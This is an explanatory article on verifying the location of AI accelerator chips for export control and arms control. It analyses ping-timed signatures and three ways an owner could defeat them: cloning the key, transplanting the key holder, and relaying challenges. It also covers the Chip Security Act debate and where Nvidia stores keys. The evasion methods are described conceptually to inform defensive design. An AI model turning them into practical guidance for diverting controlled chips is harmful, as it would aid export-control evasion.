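# Transplanting, cloning and relaying: three ways to separate an AI chip's identity from its compute

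## What a chip identity check proves and three ways to defeat it

Chip tracking means checking where an AI accelerator is after it has been sold. AI accelerators are processors for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models; the best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). In most tracking schemes, each chip comes with a secret number, its identity key, and a distant party, the verifier, sends a question that nobody can answer correctly without that key. If the answer is correct and prompt, the verifier infers the location of the compute, the silicon that does the AI calculations. An owner who wants to run the compute somewhere else can make that inference unreliable in three ways: copy the key into another device (cloning), move the part that holds the key away from the compute (transplanting), or leave the two together and forward the verifier's questions to them (relaying).

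Smuggling is the main reason to track chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that these controls govern sales and don't establish where the chips end up. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because such estimates extrapolate from the cases investigators happened to find. The routes are better documented, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to map several, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. In October 2026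 US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user paperwork. *5G CATS* notes that in cases like this, investigators pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

Arms control is another motive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat locating compute as the basis for most other checks, because a government can hardly confirm that a rival's chips are not training a forbidden model if it does not know where the chips are.

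Tracking is also close to becoming mandatory. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's defence authorisation act, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has made its Fleet Intelligence verification tool a requirement for cloud operators outside the United States, though the company gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

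Inspectors already check hardware in person, but smugglers can fool them with replicas. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for machines that had already gone to China. A sticker is poor proof of identity because anyone can print it or peel it off. The paper suggests using serial numbers only as a first screen, then requesting cryptographic proof from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

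### One check, step by step

Suppose a Japanese company buys a server with one export-controlled GPU and declares that the server will run in Tokyo. The example comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that much later work builds on. The nearest landmark, a trusted server at a known location that times a chip's responses, is in Osaka.

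The check begins with registration. Before the sale, the manufacturer gives the chip two matching numbers, an identity key and a public key. The identity key stays secret inside the hardware and is used to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to test those signatures, but not to make them. The key holder is the physical part that stores and uses the identity key, and it may or may not be part of the compute die. The manufacturer also issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A chip registry then records the chip's identity, its owner and its declared location, in this case Tokyo.

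Even this clerical step can go wrong. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) notes that a well-known key-exchange protocol fails if an attacker registers someone else's public key as its own. An attacker can do this when the certifying authority does not require applicants to prove they hold the matching private key. A careful registrar would therefore have each chip sign something at enrolment to prove it holds its private key.

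Some time after the server goes into operation, the verifier sends it a challenge, an unpredictable number never used before. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, explain that if the verifier repeated a challenge, an adversary could store the first answer, move the chip, and send the stored answer from then on. The number must also come from a range too large to enumerate, or the adversary could collect answers in advance. Rajaraman and colleagues randomise the timing too, so that nobody can predict when the next challenge will arrive.

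The key holder signs the number with the identity key and returns it. This is a challenge-response exchange. An attestation is a statement the hardware signs about its identity and its state, such as the firmware it is running. Nvidia already offers attestation for its Hopper and Blackwell chips, but it covers the firmware and the confidential-computing mode, not the chip's location.

Most GPUs cannot run this protocol over the network by themselves. In a proposal with no named author, which has the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's CPU runs the protocol for the GPU and passes along signed messages. The CPU belongs to the owner, who may be the person under suspicion.

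In ping-based location verification, the landmark records when the challenge left and when the signature came back, so the owner gains nothing by setting the server's clock wrong. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, the average that IAPS uses for Tokyo to Osaka, therefore means the answer came from within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China.

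Finally, the verifier checks whether the signature matches the public key in the registry and whether the time fits the declared location. In the 5G CATS design, where the GPU package contains its own mobile radio, the verifier accepts a round only if the message authentication, the round's serial number, the identity of the radio cell and the round-trip time all pass. One failed round proves little because network traffic sometimes takes odd routes, so the unsigned proposal would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method cannot detect diversion before somebody installs the chip and connects it.

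A smuggler who makes no attempt to defeat this check will fail it. If the Japanese company resells the server to a buyer in Shanghai who lets it respond from there, the one-way time to Osaka rises to about 24 milliseconds. That time allows a distance of up to 4,848 kilometres, so the verifier can no longer exclude China.

### What has to be true for the inference to hold

If a valid signature reaches Osaka in the time an honest server in Tokyo would need, the verifier can rule out forgery and replay. Forging the signature would require the key, and an old signature wouldn't match the new challenge. So something able to use the key must have answered in time.

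A device can use the key if it contains a copy, if someone has fitted it with the key holder, or if it has a fast connection to a key holder far away. None of these devices needs to contain the compute that the registry lists. IAPS divides the check into a timing part and a "cryptographic proof of identity", and states that the identity part assumes the chip keeps its secret key from adversaries. Secrecy is necessary, but it doesn't prevent someone from moving the key holder or connecting to it remotely, because the key stays secret in both cases.

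To get from the answer to the compute, the verifier needs a chain of three links:

```
place of the compute
   = place of the registered key holder     (attachment)
   = place of the device that signed        (sole possession)
   = place the answer came from             (presence)
```

Attachment means the key holder is still joined to the compute it left the factory with. Sole possession means no other device has the key, so the device that signed must be the registered key holder. Presence means the signing device is at the point the answer was sent from, with no hidden onward connection. The landmark's timing places that point near Tokyo, so if all three links hold, the compute is near Tokyo too.

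If a cheating owner has the compute in Shanghai and wants the answer to come from Tokyo, the top and bottom of the chain are different places, so at least one of the equalities linking them must be false. Cloning, transplanting and relaying each make exactly one equality false. They are the only simple ways to pass the check with the compute elsewhere, provided that the registry is correct and the verifier's equipment can be trusted.

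Those provisos matter because an attacker who takes over landmarks can make them report false times. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. But this attack targets the verifier's instruments and does not change the relation between key and compute.

### The same server under each attack

**Cloning** breaks sole possession of the identity key. The owner extracts the key from the genuine chip and loads it into a cheap device in Tokyo. This device is a decoy, meaning equipment at the declared site that answers for compute located elsewhere. The GPU works in Shanghai with its original key holder still attached and does not communicate with the landmarks. When a challenge arrives, the decoy signs it with the copied key. The signature is valid because a digital signature does not show which copy of the key made it,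 and it arrives on time because the decoy is in Tokyo. The verifier could detect the second copy only if the two were used in conflicting ways.

Extracting the key is the hard part. Unlike an ordinary key thief, the attacker must leave the chip in working order, because he wants its compute. It would be the same attack even if the owner erased the original key after copying it and only one key remained, because the device that signs would still not be the registered key holder.

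In **transplanting**, the owner separates the key holder from the GPU, builds it into a decoy that gives it power and a network connection, and sends the GPU to Shanghai. Everything the verifier can test about the key still holds, because there is one copy, it is in the part where the manufacturer put it, and that part is in Tokyo. Only the attachment between the key holder and the GPU has failed. Stronger protection of the key's contents would not have helped, since no secret has leaked, and the answer comes back exactly as fast as it would from an intact chip.

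Transplanting works only if the component holding the key can be separated from the compute and the compute can run without it. Both conditions depend on where in the server the manufacturer puts the key. IAPS asks for keys to be stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that is often a separate chip, "or a similar solution", but it lists their location among the details still to settle. Its scheme therefore leaves open whether transplanting is possible.

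**Relaying** does not alter the hardware. The complete server, including the key holder and the compute, runs in Shanghai, while Tokyo has only a network box without a key. The box forwards the challenge to Shanghai, where the genuine key holder signs it, and then passes the signature on to Osaka. There is still only one copy of the key, and it is attached to the right compute. The presence link fails because the signature was made in Shanghai, although the answer was sent from Tokyo.

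Of the three attacks, only relaying adds delay to the exchange. The detour adds about 10 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, round trip, or roughly 18 milliseconds between Tokyo and Shanghai. A landmark in Osaka should detect that. A landmark might well miss the extra millisecond or so between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometres apart, depending on how much delay the verifier tolerates in honest answers. Rajaraman and colleagues keep a time limit in their protocol because it is the only check that detects a relay which forwards valid messages unchanged.

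The forwarding box need not stand at the declared address either. If landmarks send their challenges over the public internet, the attacker can instead lease a private fibre that brings the chip's traffic out near the landmark. IAPS discusses this under delay attacks. The 5G CATS design gives the attacker less freedom because the mobile carrier keeps its own record of which radio cell each chip is attached to. An imitation cell in Shanghai would not appear in that record under the approved cell's identity, so the attacker has to relay the traffic through the real cell at the approved site.

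| Case | What stands in Tokyo | Where the key is | Copies | What the verifier sees | Broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | Key holder and compute | Tokyo | One | Valid answer, on time | None |
| Cloning | Decoy with a copied key | Tokyo and Shanghai | Two | Valid answer, on time | Sole possession |
| Transplanting | Decoy with the original key holder | Tokyo | One | Valid answer, on time | Attachment |
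| Relaying | Forwarding box without a key | Shanghai | One | Valid answer, late by the length of the detour | Presence |

An attacker can also break more than one link. For example, he could collect transplanted key holders in one building in a third country and relay each one's answers to its declared site. This would require fewer decoys, but relaying would bring back the delay.

Transplanting and cloning also have counterparts that involve only labels, not cryptography. Avellar and Grunewald warn staff who receive chips for inspection about serial-number swapping, where someone moves the identifier from one chip to another (transplanting), and about replicas that bear the correct identifiers and are substituted for the genuine chip (cloning).

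### Other names for the same attacks

Papers on chip tracking rarely use the terms transplanting, cloning and relaying, and they often describe two or three of these attacks as one. Scher and Thiergart write of key extraction, which they say would let other chips pass as the one the verifier has in mind. This is cloning, named after the step that precedes it. Others would call it impersonation, but that term also covers attacks in which no key is copied. Sethi and colleagues report its use for a case where an adversary has replaced a rental car's entertainment system, so that the driver pairs a phone with the wrong machine.

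Relaying has the most names because computer security researchers studied it long before AI chips mattered. Sethi and colleagues trace one name, the cuckoo attack, to Bryan Parno's work on trusted computing, which equips computers with security modules that can attest to the computers' software. A user can verify cryptographically that a genuine module is answering without knowing whether it is in the computer on the desk. In a cuckoo attack, that computer forwards the user's questions to a genuine machine elsewhere. In the literature on pairing wireless devices, a machine that does this is called a "proxy".

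Sethi and colleagues report a similar distinction in research on trusted computing. Existence checking establishes that a genuine security module is answering, while residence checking establishes that the module is inside one particular device. Residence covers both attachment and presence, as defined above, so the term does not separate transplanting from relaying. Sethi and colleagues also argue that the weakness in device pairing comes from how the user identifies the device, not from technical errors in the protocol. The user picks out a device by physical access to it, but nothing in the messages corresponds to that access. The same problem applies to chips, and a verifier in Osaka is worse off than those users because it cannot touch the server in Tokyo at all.

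Bundling the three attacks together affects what a design protects against. The unsigned proposal requires that the server's CPU must not duplicate the GPU's credentials or gain remote access to them. This requirement covers cloning and relaying but not transplanting, perhaps because the proposal assumes that the key is stored on the chip itself. Tee and Happel say that identity checks exist to stop an adversary from relocating the chip "while leaving a decoy in place to respond to the challenges". All three attacks fit that description, because the decoy could contain a copied key, contain the original key holder, or have no key and forward the challenges. The weakness they then name is that someone with physical access could extract the key, and they propose identifying the GPU by a measured fingerprint of its manufacturing differences instead of by a stored key.

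## Four views of what chip tracking should rely on

Researchers, lawmakers and chipmakers disagree about which of these attacks matter in practice, and so about what tracking should rely on. Some would use the keys that chips already have and time the chips' responses. Others expect owners to extract those keys, and would identify each chip by measuring its silicon. A third proposal is to seal the key and the compute together, so that nobody can reach either without destroying the key or leaving a trace. Much of the chip industry considers any mandate premature. The sides disagree partly because they imagine different cheats, who may be smugglers working for profit, owners with well-equipped laboratories, or governments.

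### Signed, timed answers are good enough

Brass and Aarne set out the first view in their 2024 report for IAPS. They compared three ways for a regulator to learn where a chip is. The chip can calculate and report its own position, for example from GPS, but about $200 of equipment can fake a GPS signal. It can report which mobile masts and wifi routers are in range, but this relies on insecure protocols and usually requires an extra antenna. Or it can exchange timed messages with landmarks. Timing is the least precise of the three, locating a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres depending on the method. That is often enough to show that a chip is outside China, and timing probably requires no new hardware. Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

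Supporters of this view aim to find and break up large smuggling rings, and location checks help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. They do not expect to stop every smuggler. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner that complete prevention would be impossible.

Brass and Aarne would investigate a chip that answers from Shanghai, but also one that stops answering or whose usual response time suddenly changes, although a change in the data centre's network connection could also cause a new response time. The registry shows who bought the chip, so investigators know whose supply chain to examine. An owner who moves his chips therefore has to keep a believable answer coming from the declared site for each one, for as long as the checks continue. Brass and Aarne concluded that this would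 probably make evasion impractical for most non-state opponents.

Honest buyers could also benefit. In the IAPS scheme, owners use the chip to support their own claims about where it is, and the verifier learns only an approximate location. Brass and Aarne argue that if those claims are credible, governments may have less need for export bans or licence requirements that cover whole countries.

Avellar and Grunewald reach a similar position by asking what enforcement officials could do in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, so they looked for checks that could be running within about a year, with private firms doing much of the work. They rated ten, covering the location, users and uses of chips. Timing was the only one they rated both highly effective and not invasive. They rated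 on-site inspections equally effective, but these require a visit to the data centre, and a cheat can stage a video inspection, perhaps with an AI-generated feed.

They would run the timing check continuously and send inspectors when something looks wrong. Each method can catch evasion that the other misses. A small decoy with a valid key can pass a landmark's timing check, but an inspector who opens the rack and checks that a GPU is running should detect it. They think any single tool can probably be evaded, but an imperfect one is still worth having if it makes evasion harder.

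The CSET report offers a standard that BIS could apply to any method. A location check must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise and his colleagues assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and timed pings. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the standard. Its cost simulations favour pings over inspections, though Feldgoise adds that pings have serious limitations.

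How secure a check is depends on the opponent. Brass and Aarne accept that moderately or highly capable adversaries could manipulate the timing, for example with private fibre. They take relaying most seriously, with about six pages of their report on delay attacks and about one on how a chip proves its identity. They set cloning aside by assuming the key stays secret, and they leave transplanting open.

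The assumption is easier to defend for smuggling than it may look. If each chip has its own key and no common flaw exposes all the keys, a smuggler with 1,000 chips must extract 1,000 keys without breaking the chips. The assumption is weaker against someone who needs only a few chips, or who has years to develop a method that works on every chip of the same model.

### Owners can extract keys, so identify the silicon

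Tee and Happel start from the fact that the cheat may own the chip. He can keep it in a laboratory for as long as he likes and destroy a few chips while learning how to open the rest. Current schemes would use keys from Nvidia's confidential computing, a set of features for protecting data while the chip processes it. Nvidia does not intend these features to withstand advanced physical attacks, according to its own white paper, which Tee and Happel cite. They also cite research on recovering secrets from chips with laboratory instruments.

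Their remedy, the fingerprint, uses a program that reveals small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. Before sale, the manufacturer would run the program on every chip with many random starting numbers (seeds) and record the results. To check a chip later, the verifier would send a seed it has not used before and compare the result with the record. In a first test on 24 Nvidia GPUs, this method identified the right chip almost every time.

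With a fingerprint, there is no short number to steal. The verifier could also keep several measuring programs in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to fake a chip's results on one program cannot be sure of passing the next check. But the manufacturer would have to record every chip's results on the reserve programs before selling it.

Unlike a key-based check, a fingerprint check can't be defeated by copying a key, but it fails if someone can produce the chip's results in time without access to the chip. Tee and Happel say this is difficult to rule out, and they have not shown that their program does so. Their argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of keys than as a case that fingerprints are ready to replace them.

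Cloning is the decisive attack for this view. Transplanting is mostly not a threat, because the measurement comes from the processors that do the calculations and there is no separate part holding a key to remove. Relaying remains possible, since a GPU in Shanghai can compute its own fingerprint and send the result through Tokyo, so Tee and Happel's approach depends on timing as much as Brass and Aarne's does. Theirs has the added problem that the program itself takes time to run. If that time varies, or an owner can speed the program up, the difference can hide the extra distance.

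### Seal the key and the compute together

Tracking chips is harder under an arms control agreement, because the opponent is a state. Brass and Aarne thought that timed answers and a registry would defeat most non-state opponents, but a state can staff a laboratory, lay its own fibre and keep investigators away from a site. Criminal penalties help deter smugglers but are little use against a government. An error in a chip's location also does more damage, because the other checks that Scher and Thiergart describe depend on knowing where the chip is.

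The proposed solution is to put the key holder and the compute in one tamper-resistant unit. If someone tried to open it, the unit would erase the key, or at least show damage that an inspector could recognise. The same seal would then guard against both extracting the key, which protects sole possession, and removing the key holder, which protects attachment. The 5G CATS design provides part of this protection, because a radio inside the GPU package should be difficult to separate from the GPU, but the package would still need protection against being opened.

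Sealing has practical drawbacks that a software check avoids. It requires new hardware, so chips already in use would have to be retrofitted. An owner can't freely repair a server that destroys its key when opened. A state would also have to be confident that a sealed unit, which its rival may have designed, does nothing except answer challenges. These drawbacks are hard to justify for catching a reseller with a few hundred servers, but they seem more reasonable if a government is deciding whether to limit its own AI development because its rival has promised to do the same.

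This view gives transplanting far more weight than the others do. Brass and Aarne leave the problem unsolved, and Tee and Happel avoid it by not using a key. But sealing does not stop relaying, because an intact sealed server in Shanghai can still sign a challenge forwarded from Tokyo. Verifiers would need response times or inspectors to locate the server.

### Mandates are untested and perhaps infeasible

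The fourth view is about whether governments should require tracking at all. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes another statement, in which the association warned that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could undermine global trust in American chips. In a letter, technology and semiconductor trade associations asked for years of further review, with validation "at a global deployment scale" before the requirement takes effect.

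The case for waiting rests largely on the harm a mandate could do to honest customers. A mandate would put a new mechanism into a great many of their machines, and a vulnerability in that mechanism could expose all of them. Foreign buyers who suspect that the US government can watch or interfere with their chips may also look for other suppliers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that the bill would require the Commerce Secretary to make sure tracking mechanisms do not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities, but warns that a poorly calibrated law could erode trust in US chips.

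CSIS also comes closer than the industry association to addressing the three attacks. It points out that the draft does not specify how to verify a chip's location once someone has compromised its trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor that can attest to what runs in it. The draft also does not specify what enforcement would follow if users sent false signals. The trade associations' main objections would apply even if every owner were honest, because the system might still be unreliable or expensive.

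Supporters of the bill reply that nobody can validate a system at global scale before deploying it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, calls the demand for such validation a Catch-22. It points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, also cites H100 demonstrations and backs the bill. GeoComply has signed a letter in favour of the bill, but it sells location verification and so has a commercial interest in it.

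Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the AI chips in its data centres for security purposes. This partly answers the worry about scale, because it shows that a company can keep track of a large number of chips. It doesn't test tracking against an owner who wants to deceive the verifier, because Google both owns and checks the chips and so has no reason to build a decoy.

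Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and co-sponsor of the bill, challenged the industry's position more directly. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the tracking measures. According to Newsroom America's report of his account, they put nothing in writing but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

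Foster's account is second-hand and helps the case for his own bill, but it is plausible because it fits what Nvidia has said about software-based verification and what the prototypes show. It also conflicts less with the industry's position than it first appears, because Nvidia's engineers could be confident that a GPU can sign a timed challenge while the association doubts that a worldwide system would work reliably. Neither statement establishes whether the check would catch an owner who clones a key or moves a key holder.

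### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the data could also indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

A year later the company was more open. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has noted that he earlier claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence as technology deployed "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".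 He also said no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software Nvidia will require of cloud operators abroad can track processors for US government audits. This weakens any claim that tracking is impossible, because Nvidia is now asking customers to accept a form of it. It is unclear how well the software would work against a determined cheat. Huang did not explain in his testimony how it would tell a genuine GPU from a decoy with a copied key or a transplanted key holder. Helping cooperative customers keep an inventory is easier than checking on customers who want to hide their chips.

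### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has become more flexible since its introduction. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025 (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*), and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a companion bill on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Foster's proposal gave the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. An August 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year and required that, before export, each covered chip have a security mechanism that "permits location verification".

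The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's central requirement, a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require this, "to the maximum extent practicable", for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, assurances from companies and ping-based signals. Pings are the most demanding because the GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online.

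Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects to the word "periodic". If owners can predict an inspection, they can move incriminating equipment before it begins, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sees the flexibility as a strength because audits can be used to check machines that operate offline. Both points are fair, since an offline machine cannot respond to a landmark and a predictable audit gives a smuggler time to set up replicas like those in the Super Micro case.

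The wording is compatible with each of the first three views. Timed pings with existing keys, a fingerprint check, a sealed unit or even an audit with no cryptography could count as a chip security mechanism. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department interprets "reliable". The department could accept a system that catches most careless smugglers, or require evidence that a decoy with a transplanted key holder would fail the check.

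At first, a failed check would also mainly give investigators a lead, because the draft that CSIS analysed defers more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Brass and Aarne discuss a stricter response, "region locking", in which a chip stops working or loses some capabilities if nobody can verify its location.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved sharply. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other China-focused measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense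 Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and reports that congressional leaders could release the defence bill within days. The final text may still differ from the version the House committee passed in March.

### The questions that divide the views

Someone who believes that keys are safe and firmly attached to the compute has little reason to pay for fingerprints or sealed enclosures. Someone who doubts either will find a prompt, valid signature much less reassuring. The choice between the views comes down to six questions:

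1. Where does the identity key sit? It could be in the compute die, in a TPM or in the small computer that manages the server, and the choice determines whether an owner has anything convenient to transplant.

2. Do response times expose a relay? The first three views all need some way to detect forwarded answers, and the first two depend on timing for it.

3. Can an owner copy the key and still use the chip? Brass and Aarne assume that he cannot, and Tee and Happel expect that he might. The cost per chip matters here as much as the possibility, because a method that takes weeks of laboratory work threatens a treaty more than it threatens a check on bulk smuggling.

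4. Can an owner move the key holder and leave the compute working? If so, the verifier needs some form of binding, a physical or cryptographic link that makes the key unusable without its own compute.

5. Do fingerprints work outside a small test? They would have to distinguish very large numbers of chips and remain stable through years of use. They would also have to resist imitation by owners who can study the chip at leisure.

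6. How much evasion can the verifier tolerate? Export officials can miss some diverted chips and still break up a smuggling ring. A government relying on a treaty may have much less room for error, especially if its rival could hide enough compute to train a forbidden model. The industry's question is related, since a check that misses too many smugglers may not justify its cost to honest customers.

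## Where the identity key can sit in an AI server

An AI server has several parts that could hold an identity key, and most of them do no AI calculations. A typical server has eight accelerators, plus one or two host CPUs that run the operating system and send the accelerators their work. It also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that manages the server, and often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A valid signature identifies the part that holds the key, so it is evidence about an accelerator only if the owner can't easily separate that part from the accelerator.

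### From the compute die outward

The key can be on the compute die itself, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Manufacturers can burn it into fuses, tiny circuit elements that can be written only once. A valid answer then certifies the die. To transplant the key, an owner would have to cut the security circuit out of the silicon and keep both pieces working, which is unrealistic. Cloning remains possible in principle, if the owner can read out the key without breaking the chip.

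Even a die-level signature shows only that the security circuit works, not that the chip can compute, so a GPU with broken cores might still produce one. This is little help to a smuggler, because a broken GPU can sign only with its own key, and each working GPU he moves needs a signature from its own key.

The key can also be in a second die within the same package, the sealed component that server makers buy as "the GPU". Packages already combine several dies. The H100 has memory stacks next to its compute die, and Nvidia's newer B200 has two compute dies. The radio in the 5G CATS design would also be inside the package. A valid answer certifies the package, and transplanting means opening it and separating the dies without breaking either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes modern GPU packages as many-layered and densely wired, so opening one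 to probe it is likely to damage the silicon permanently. The paper is concerned with data theft, but the same construction would hinder someone trying to remove a die.

Outside the package, the accelerator's circuit board can carry a separate security chip. Nvidia calls its version an external root of trust. A root of trust starts the chain of checks when a device powers on, and every later check relies on it. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about the H100's security processors, an Nvidia engineer said that this chip controls the flash memory that stores the firmware. It can attest to itself and to the flash contents without going through the host CPU. Nvidia gives these chips their own certificates, and *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out certificates from anyone else.

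An answer from such a chip certifies the board, provided that the chip is still on it. The signed report also includes measurements of the component that the security chip protects. These are short digests of firmware, so a correct measurement shows which software is present but not which piece of silicon is running it. Two components with the same firmware have the same digest. Nvidia's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, for example, lists a single set of expected values for both switch chips in one of its units, because they should normally run identical firmware.

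To transplant this key, an owner would have to detach the security chip and still get the GPU to run. The Nvidia engineer described the external chip as part of the start-up chain "if present", so the H100 does not always need one, but a board designed around the chip might not start without it. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a secondary processor beside existing AI chips to attest to their location. That processor's key could be transplanted too, unless the designers also tied the processor to the GPU.

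Further out still, the key can be on the server's motherboard, in a TPM or in the BMC's security chip. A valid answer then certifies the motherboard at most. Transplanting is much easier here because technicians replace TPMs during normal maintenance. Nvidia's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* gives instructions for its eight-GPU DGX H100 and H200 systems, and *Motherboard Tray* lists the TPM as a serviceable part of the newer DGX B200. The owner may not even need to remove the chip, since he can leave the motherboard in Tokyo and take out the GPUs.

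A BMC seems better placed to verify which GPUs a server contains because it can list them and has its own network connection. But altered BMC firmware could report GPUs that have been removed. Nvidia's security chips measure that firmware in some systems, which should expose the change, though an imitation device could still send the expected inventory data to an unaltered BMC.

Server CPUs from Intel and AMD also have attestation keys for signing reports about confidential virtual machines, which are software environments that the server's operator cannot read. An answer signed with one of these keys certifies the CPU, but the accelerators can run with another compatible CPU, so the owner loses little by leaving the original behind.

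A label or serial number doesn't prove that a particular chip is present, since anyone who has seen it can copy it. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually relabel GPUs in a third country such as Malaysia before shipping them to China. An unsigned serial number that software reads from the chip has the same weakness.

| Placement | A valid answer certifies | To transplant, separate | To clone, read out | To relay, control |
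|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | The die | The security circuit from the rest of the silicon | A key inside the compute die | The network path |
| Another die in the package | The package | Two dies inside a sealed package | A key inside the security die | The network path |
| Security chip on the accelerator board | The board, if the chip is still on it | The security chip from the GPU | A key inside the security chip | The network path |
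| TPM or BMC on the server board | The server board | The TPM or the whole motherboard from the GPUs | A key inside the TPM or the BMC's security chip | The network path |
| Host CPU | The CPU | The CPU from the GPUs | A key inside the CPU | The network path |
| Label or serial number | Nothing physical | The label from the chip | A visible number | Any channel that can carry the number |

### Why a safer place for one attack may not help with another

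Transplanting gets harder the deeper the key sits inside the server, because the owner has to break a stronger physical connection. A GPU can be removed from a server as part of maintenance, but removing a die from a package may destroy both parts.

The difficulty of cloning depends on how hard it is to read the key out of the component that holds it, and moving the key closer to the compute die doesn't necessarily make that harder. A TPM can be very hard to read even if it is easy to unplug. A compute die that stored its key where ordinary software could read it would be trivial to clone, although it would resist transplanting. A failed attempt to extract the key from a TPM ruins a replaceable part, but on a compute die it can ruin the accelerator the owner was trying to keep.

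Relaying is possible wherever the key sits, because the attacker leaves the key in place and needs only the server's network connection, which an owner normally controls. Moving the key from a TPM into the die therefore does nothing to prevent relaying.

Where the key sits explains some of the disagreement between the main proposals. Tee and Happel worry mostly about extraction because the keys they criticise are already on the chip, where transplanting is impractical. IAPS leaves the placement open. The unsigned proposal refers to "on-chip Trusted Platform Modules". If "on-chip" means inside the compute die, the proposal largely avoids transplanting, but TPMs like those in Nvidia's DGX servers would not prevent it because they are removable.

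### What is known about Nvidia's and AMD's keys

Nvidia puts a unique key in each H100. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key needed for location tracking is already in the processor. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) supports him. It describes an on-die root of trust that verifies a key "fused onto the GPU". The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell is its successor.

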